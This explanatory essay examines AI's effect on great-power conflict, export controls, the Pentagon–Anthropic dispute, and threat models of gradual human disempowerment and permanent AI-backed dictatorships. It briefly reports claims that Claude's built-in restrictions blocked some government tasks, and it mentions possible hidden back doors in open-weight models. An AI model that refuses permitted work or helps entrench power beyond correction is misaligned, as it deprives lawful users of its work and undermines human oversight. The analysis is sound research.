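Unlike an accidental escalation, a war over a shift in power can start between governments that understand the situation perfectly, as *Rationalist Explanations for War* (James Fearon, 1995) and *War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) explain. War is destructive, so two states could both do better by agreeing on whatever division the war would have produced. But a state that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep that agreement once it can demand more, so the other state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

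In a simple version, two states divide a flow of benefits worth 1 per period, such as the income from a disputed territory. The rising state would win a war with probability *p* now and *q* from the next period on. A war settles ownership for good and costs the declining state a share *c* of the flow in every period. Both states value a benefit one period away at *d* times the same benefit today, where *d* is the discount factor.

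If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 1 − *p* − *c* per period for ever, which is worth (1 − *p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) today. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the whole flow, 1, in this period. After that, the rising state is stronger and gives it only as much as it could get by fighting, which is 1 − *q* − *c* per period. Attacking is better when

(1 − *p* − *c*)/(1 − *d*) > 1 + *d*(1 − *q* − *c*)/(1 − *d*),

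which simplifies to *dq* − *p* > (1 − *d*)*c*.

If *p* = 0.4, *d* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 0.02, and attacking now is worth (1 − 0.4 − 0.2)/0.1 = 4. The table shows what the rising state would have to hand over in this period to make waiting worth 4 as well.

| *q* | *dq* − *p* | Value today of the declining state's later share | Payment needed now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
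| 0.45 | 0.005 | 3.15 | 0.85 | Peace |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.70 | 1.30 | War |
| 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 3.10 | War |

If the rising state's chance of winning is about to jump from 0.4 to 0.7, it would have to concede 3.1 to prevent an attack, but it has only 1 to give. If its chance is about to rise to only 0.45, it would have to concede 0.85, which it can do. It can prevent an attack this way only if its later chance of winning, *q*, is no higher than about 0.467.

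Slow progress is safer in this model because the rising state can spread its concessions over time. Suppose its chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.7 in six steps of 0.05, one per period. The amount it must concede starts at 0.85 and falls to 0.60 by the last step, so it can keep the peace throughout. The same total shift in power caused a war when it happened in one jump. For this reason, an intelligence explosion would be dangerous even if the leading state had no wish to attack anyone, whereas steady progress gives governments time to renegotiate.

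Among many simplifications, the model assumes that both states know *p* and *q*. In reality, no general can say how much a better language model would change the chance of winning a war. A government that overestimates a rival's next language model could attack to prevent a jump in power that would never have happened. Secrecy and exaggerated company announcements make this more likely.

Nuclear weapons reduce the incentive to attack. In the example with *q* = 0.7, the declining state would hold back if war cost it more than 2.3 per period, over twice the value of everything in dispute. A nuclear war could easily cost that much. But a worried state could instead sabotage a data centre or a power line and hope that the other side would not retaliate too severely. The cost of war, *c*, would then look small when the state was deciding whether to attack.

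The rising state also has options that the model omits, such as letting inspectors in, sharing some of the technology or slowing down. Leaders also have to consider allies, voters and generals, and many shifts in power have passed without a war between the two states. When the United States overtook Britain around 1900, for example, the two governments settled their disputes by negotiation.

### What have export controls done?

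In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. In the model's terms, the aim is to keep a rival's *q* from jumping. China can apply the same reasoning to the United States, which has the chips and so looks like the rising power from Beijing.

The controls made chips scarce. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But the controls didn't stop DeepSeek from building good models. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips of a weaker type that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules, which Washington tightened a year later. Smugglers also got around the rules. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in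 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Kimi's 93-day lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. The controls may limit how many people can use a model more than how good it is, because training happens once but every additional user needs more computing power. If Ding is right that widespread use decides national power, a chip shortage could hurt China more than model rankings suggest.

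American export controls on chips also have drawbacks. Nvidia loses sales, and Chinese companies get a protected market in which to develop their own chips. Beijing has added to that protection by discouraging them from buying Nvidia's products. China can also retaliate. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, then suspended them for a year after talks with Donald Trump. That December, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the American government taking 25% of the revenue. A president may trade controls away in the next negotiation, which makes it hard for anyone, including the companies that must obey them, to make long-term plans.

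An older example suggests that such measures can at best delay the spread of a technology. Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843, but craftsmen took their knowledge of the designs abroad, and other countries built the machines.

### When a government depends on a company

Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 80% of the AI computing power in their sample in 2025, up from 40% in 2019. Governments therefore rent or buy much of their AI from companies, under contracts that may restrict how they use it.

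American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to remove its limits on the models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would either designate it a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused, and Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

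The Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which it had never done to an American company before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had acted under two laws.

The government argues that an elected commander-in-chief should decide how the armed forces fight, and that the military can't rely on software whose maker might object during an operation. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. The company answered that it had never objected to a particular operation, that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that existing law didn't anticipate what AI can do with data on citizens. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

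The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Question | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Claude a security risk? | The government had no real basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage it | Yes, since built-in restrictions had already blocked some government tasks |
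| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, it wanted to make an example of a critic | No, it acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes, Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

The courts read some of the same facts differently. The Washington majority saw Anthropic's power to shape how Claude behaves as a reason for concern. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the judges had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The California judge, Rita Lin, noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other such black box. She also found that Anthropic could not access the models once the military was running them, and that the limits on military use existed only in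 the contract. One much-discussed refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

The dissenting judge in Washington, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish companies for refusing its demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, and both decisions stand until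 it does. Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so the legal dispute is about the penalties. The balance of power depends more on whether the government can find a substitute, because it can exclude a supplier of something vital only if it has others. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation and described the issue as how the military "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. Lin found that the Pentagon kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and that the government was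 still discussing work on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

Ukraine had less choice in 2022. Its army depended on Elon Musk's Starlink satellites, so Musk could limit where it attacked. When Ukraine asked for coverage near Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships, he refused. If every leading AI company insisted on the same two limits as Anthropic, the Pentagon would be in a similar position.

People will disagree about whether companies should have the power to refuse a government. A company's refusal could stop a government from spying on its own citizens, much as an AI that refuses illegal orders could stop a coup. It could also leave soldiers without a tool that their elected government had lawfully approved, and voters can't remove the chief executive who made that decision. Competition among suppliers limits each company's power but also makes it easy for a government to find one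 that will agree to anything.

### Countries without a leading developer

Most countries can't threaten a leading AI company with anything comparable. In 2025, researchers at Oxford University counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI. The rest have to send their data abroad to use the largest models, and a foreign government could order the company that runs them to cut off access.

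Open-weight models are the cheapest protection against this. Once a ministry has downloaded Moonshot's Kimi onto its own computers, neither the company nor Beijing can switch it off. It will be a few months behind the best closed model, which hardly matters for processing tax forms or translating school books. The ministry still needs chips, and it has no guarantee that the next version will be free. A hidden bias or back door would also be hard to find, since none of the sixteen notable open releases Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data.

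Some countries build their own models. A public consortium in Switzerland trained one on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Smaller projects can be useful without competing with anyone. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal.

A country can also gain power by making something that everyone else needs. The Netherlands has no leading AI developer, but no one can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. That gives the Dutch government influence in Washington and Beijing, but also brings pressure from both. The United States pushed the Dutch government for years to restrict what ASML sells to China, and it largely complied.

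## Could these harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

Most of humanity would be able to recover from a rigged election, an accidental border war or a few years of dictatorship. Some researchers argue that harms of this size could still lead to an existential catastrophe, even if AI never improves itself explosively. They might weaken societies until a shock destroys them, or people might slowly lose influence over societies that otherwise keep running well.

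### Many lesser harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls the usual picture "decisive" risk. One overwhelming event, such as a superintelligence seizing control, kills everyone or ruins humanity's future. Accumulative risk comes from many lesser harms that build up until a shock causes a collapse. She compares it to climate change, where no single emission matters much but the total does. Her argument has roughly six steps:

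1. Many separate AI systems cause limited harm, for example in markets, elections or computer networks.
2. The harm spreads through the links between economic, political and military systems.
3. Harms from different sources meet and make one another worse.
4. As the damage builds up, societies get worse at repairing it.
5. A shock that a healthier world would have survived causes a collapse.
6. The world never recovers.

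Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order, governments are too busy with their own crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

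Harms already spread and combine on a small scale, as they did among trading programs in the flash crash of 2010. The argument that they could add up to an existential catastrophe also depends heavily on societies getting worse at repair as damage builds up, which is much less clear. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 and AI harms remove 4 points a year. If the society repairs a tenth of the missing points each year, resilience falls towards 60 and stays there, because at that level repairs also come to 4 points a year. The society is worse off but doesn't collapse. Now suppose repair slows in proportion to resilience, so that a society at 60 repairs at only 60% of the normal rate. Repairs then never exceed 2.5 points a year, so resilience keeps falling and reaches zero in the 48th year.

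Nobody has measured which version is closer to reality. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to simulate such feedback and look for early warning signs, and she acknowledges uncertainty about how different feedback loops interact.

The last step, from collapse to permanent damage, is also weak, because past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can become global. That is a good reason to expect a shock to spread, but not to expect permanent damage. Economies recovered from the pandemic, partly because vaccines and money moved through the same connections.

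### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a catastrophe could happen without a sudden final event or an AI plotting a takeover. They say the economy, culture and the state serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without people's work and thought. If AI did the work better and more cheaply, the systems would no longer need people, and people would have less money and bargaining power to steer them.

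In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and because customers earn wages too. If AI did nearly all the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want. The state would also need fewer taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

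Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what a society read, such an ideology could keep spreading however much it harmed people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but decide very little. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. They think either could be an existential catastrophe if people could never regain control.

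People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A company that kept humans in charge of every decision would lose business to competitors that didn't, and those competitors could spend their profits on lobbying against restrictions. Remedies can also create new dependence. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would no longer need jobs, but they would depend on the government without it depending on them.

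The process could begin before AI replaces anyone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants. Those teams could win by working faster, even if their output reflects human values less well, and important work would then gradually move away from what people want.

This scenario requires AI that is better than people at almost everything, though not an intelligence explosion. AI that can do most of a software company's coding is still far short of that. The argument also needs an extra step to show that humanity as a whole would lose influence, because if human shareholders owned the AI companies, the economy would still serve human wishes, though perhaps those of very few people. Kulveit and colleagues answer that owners would also hand over their decisions, because AI would work too fast for them to supervise, and that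 some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Neither has happened on a large scale. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and of major company decisions, which would at least show whether the process had begun.

Turchin and Denkenberger raised a similar worry in 2018, writing that humans could be like an endangered species within about a century. Kulveit and colleagues compare people to cattle on an industrial farm, which are numerous and well fed but have no say in how the farm runs. The cattle comparison fits the argument better, because people could lose all their influence without becoming rare.

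In the older article, Turchin and Denkenberger write that capitalism by itself could push people out of the economy, but that competition law, other laws and welfare states limit it. In the newer article, Kulveit and colleagues treat those limits as unreliable, arguing in effect that the laws exist because people have had the power to demand them. Voters who secured a share of AI's profits while the state still needed them would therefore be in a much stronger position than voters who waited.

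### From manipulation to a police state

Manipulation, shifts in power and automated force could also combine within one country. Suppose fake videos and invented citizens convince many people that their courts and elections are corrupt. A faction could then use this distrust to take over the government, and use AI policing to stop anyone from removing it.

The evidence that manipulation weakens trust is mostly indirect. *Memetic Capture* (2026) claims that social media algorithms have eroded trust in institutions across whole societies, but it cites only one work, from 2014, which is too early to cover most of the years these algorithms have been in use. Americans' trust in their government fell steeply between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s, long before social media existed. Experiments on covert persuasion have found small effects, although fakes could still make people doubt genuine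 evidence.

Distrust can help someone take power, but it isn't enough. In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed the Congress with the army's support, and polls showed that most Peruvians approved, because they had little faith in Congress or the courts. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament and to the election commission, where he suspected fraud. South Koreans also had little trust in their parliament, but its members voted within three hours to end martial law, the soldiers mostly avoided using force, and Yoon later lost office. A faction can fail at this point if legislators, judges and soldiers refuse to cooperate.

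The study of facial recognition in China, which is the best evidence on AI policing, found that the technology helped to limit unrest, but it didn't measure how long governments last. Bangladesh's government had invested heavily in surveillance and shut down the internet during the 2024 protests, but it fell that August after the army declined to fire on crowds. Surveillance can identify a protest's organisers, but it doesn't help much if there are too many protesters to arrest and the soldiers won't shoot. Automated forces would solve the problem of soldiers refusing to shoot only if they needed few human operators.

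If each of the three steps had a 20% chance of following from the one before, a manipulation campaign would have only a 0.8% chance of leading to all three. But the total risk of a lasting AI-supported dictatorship would be higher, because dictators who are already in power, or who gain it in some other way, could also use AI policing. The last step is therefore the most important one to prevent.

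### What would make a dictatorship permanent?

Past dictatorships have ended in several ways, and a ruler would have to block all of them to achieve lock-in.

| How it ended | Example | How AI might prevent this | What could still go wrong for the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | Spain after Franco's death in 1975 | AI officials keep enforcing the old ruler's wishes | Heirs fight over who controls the AI |
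| Revolt | Romania in 1989, when the army changed sides | Surveillance finds organisers, and machines don't change sides | Technicians sabotage the machines or reprogram them |
| Defeat | Germany in 1945 | Automated weapons strengthen the regime's defences | Its enemies have automated weapons too |

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the clearest account of how AI might solve the problem of succession. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions last for centuries because people can copy the text exactly. But the people who interpret the text change, and so do their loyalties. A regime could store an AI with fixed values and copy it just as exactly, so its AI officials would have the same loyalties in a hundred years. Two such regimes might also program their armies to keep a treaty forever, which would reduce the danger of defeat.

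MacAskill and Moorhouse assume an intelligence explosion, and permanence is much harder without one. An AI official from 2030 would be out of date by 2060, so the regime would have to keep replacing it with better models. Each replacement would give engineers or rival heirs a chance to change whom the AI obeyed. Foreign countries would also keep improving their AI, so the regime could not let its own fall far behind.

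A regime can be very hard to overthrow without being permanent. Suppose an ordinary dictatorship has a 2% chance of falling each year, and AI reduces this to 0.2%.

| Chance of falling each year | Average duration | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 90% | 37% |

A tenfold improvement in security would be terrible for anyone living under the regime, but the regime would still probably fall within 500 years. To make its rule permanent, it would have to keep reducing its yearly risk of falling towards zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that strict permanence may be the wrong standard. If a worldwide tyranny could fall but almost certainly wouldn't, humanity would technically keep its potential while losing most of the future it could have expected.

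A regime could threaten humanity's whole future only if it conquered or outlasted the rest of the world, or if similar regimes took hold nearly everywhere. An ordinary lead in AI probably wouldn't let one state dominate another nuclear power, so the spread of similar regimes is the more plausible danger.

### Why would nobody correct it?

The most useful objection to all these scenarios is that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*). Anyone who predicts either must also explain how the powerful would do harm and why elections, courts, rivals or revolts would fail to correct it. A society's failure to recover within some number of years doesn't prove that the loss of power is permanent, because it may recover later.

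They count three kinds of existential outcome: extinction, a collapse that humanity can never reverse, and a permanent loss of human influence. The total probability of reaching at least one of them is

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(*E* without *C*),

where *E* is any of the three outcomes, *C* is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and *Q* is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes if that catastrophe happens. Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs in the first term because it passes through a collapse. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the second because it needs no collapse.

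If the chance of such a catastrophe is 10%, and the chance of avoiding a permanent loss afterwards is 95%, the first term is 0.5%. If gradual disempowerment has a 1% chance, the total is 1.5%, and most of it comes from a process without any dramatic event. These numbers are invented, and Sienicki and Sienicki don't estimate any. But the formula shows why preparing for recovery, for example by storing food and keeping essential services able to run without computers, can reduce the first term even if it does nothing to prevent the catastrophe, though it would do little to reduce the second.

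Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment both treat people as onlookers. In both accounts, feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies also push back. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Countries also differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls its companies more tightly, so a global and permanent loss of influence would have to overcome very different institutions.

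This is fair criticism of Kasirzadeh, whose argument allows for temporary recoveries but does little to explain them. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect people to resist and argue that AI surveillance could stop them. Resistance can also fail, as it did when the British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and the machines stayed in use. Jedlička also doesn't think resistance would make the future calm, because people who expect AI to take their jobs or their freedom might start a serious conflict before it does either.

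The record of adaptation is encouraging but not conclusive. Sienicki and Sienicki note that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy developed safety standards over time, but that institutions can improve and still fall behind. Adapting may be harder in politics than it was in aviation. A plane crash is obvious, and airlines, passengers and governments all want to prevent the next one. A gradual loss of influence produces no obvious event to investigate, and some of the people in charge may benefit from it.

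Harms may also be independent of each other, which would make them much less likely to occur together. Suppose a country has a 10% chance in a given decade of each of three disasters: a collapse of trust, a major cyberattack and an attempted coup. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If one underlying cause always produces them together, it is 10%, a hundred times as high. The expected number of disasters is 0.3 in both cases, so a government that studied each risk separately would miss the difference. Dependence on the same AI model or data centres could link the disasters in this way. Governments could weaken the link by using several suppliers and keeping manual backups. Kasirzadeh proposes that regulators of different industries share data, which would help them find such links.

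### Does talk of extinction distract from lesser harms?

Critics have long complained that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords called the fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, but did not rule out a catastrophe. The same article adds that wealthy countries' focus on future suffering can leave them ignorant of present suffering in poorer ones.

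Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break the complaint into two premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets their companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. They doubt both. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. More money could also pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. Executives signed a well-known 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many academics and others with no company to promote.

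Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts the public from the harms AI already causes. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions, all on one subject: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms (such as bias and misinformation) or its benefits. A control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

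The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings.

| Rating | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

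Only the results with an asterisk are statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. Only the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment fits the distraction theory, and it narrowly missed significance (corrected *p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

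This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines, and little evidence about governments. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a parliament that spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure harms that researchers have already documented.

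Kasirzadeh thinks her theory could ease the conflict, because if lesser harms can add up to an existential catastrophe, work on them also reduces existential risk. Some measures do serve both purposes, such as protecting elections and keeping power stations independent of one another, and these would be worthwhile with or without a threat to humanity's survival. But a regulator with ten inspectors must still decide how many should examine biased hiring software and how many should test new models for dangerous abilities. Researchers would have to track budgets and staff, rather than survey answers, to find out whether talk of extinction affects that decision.
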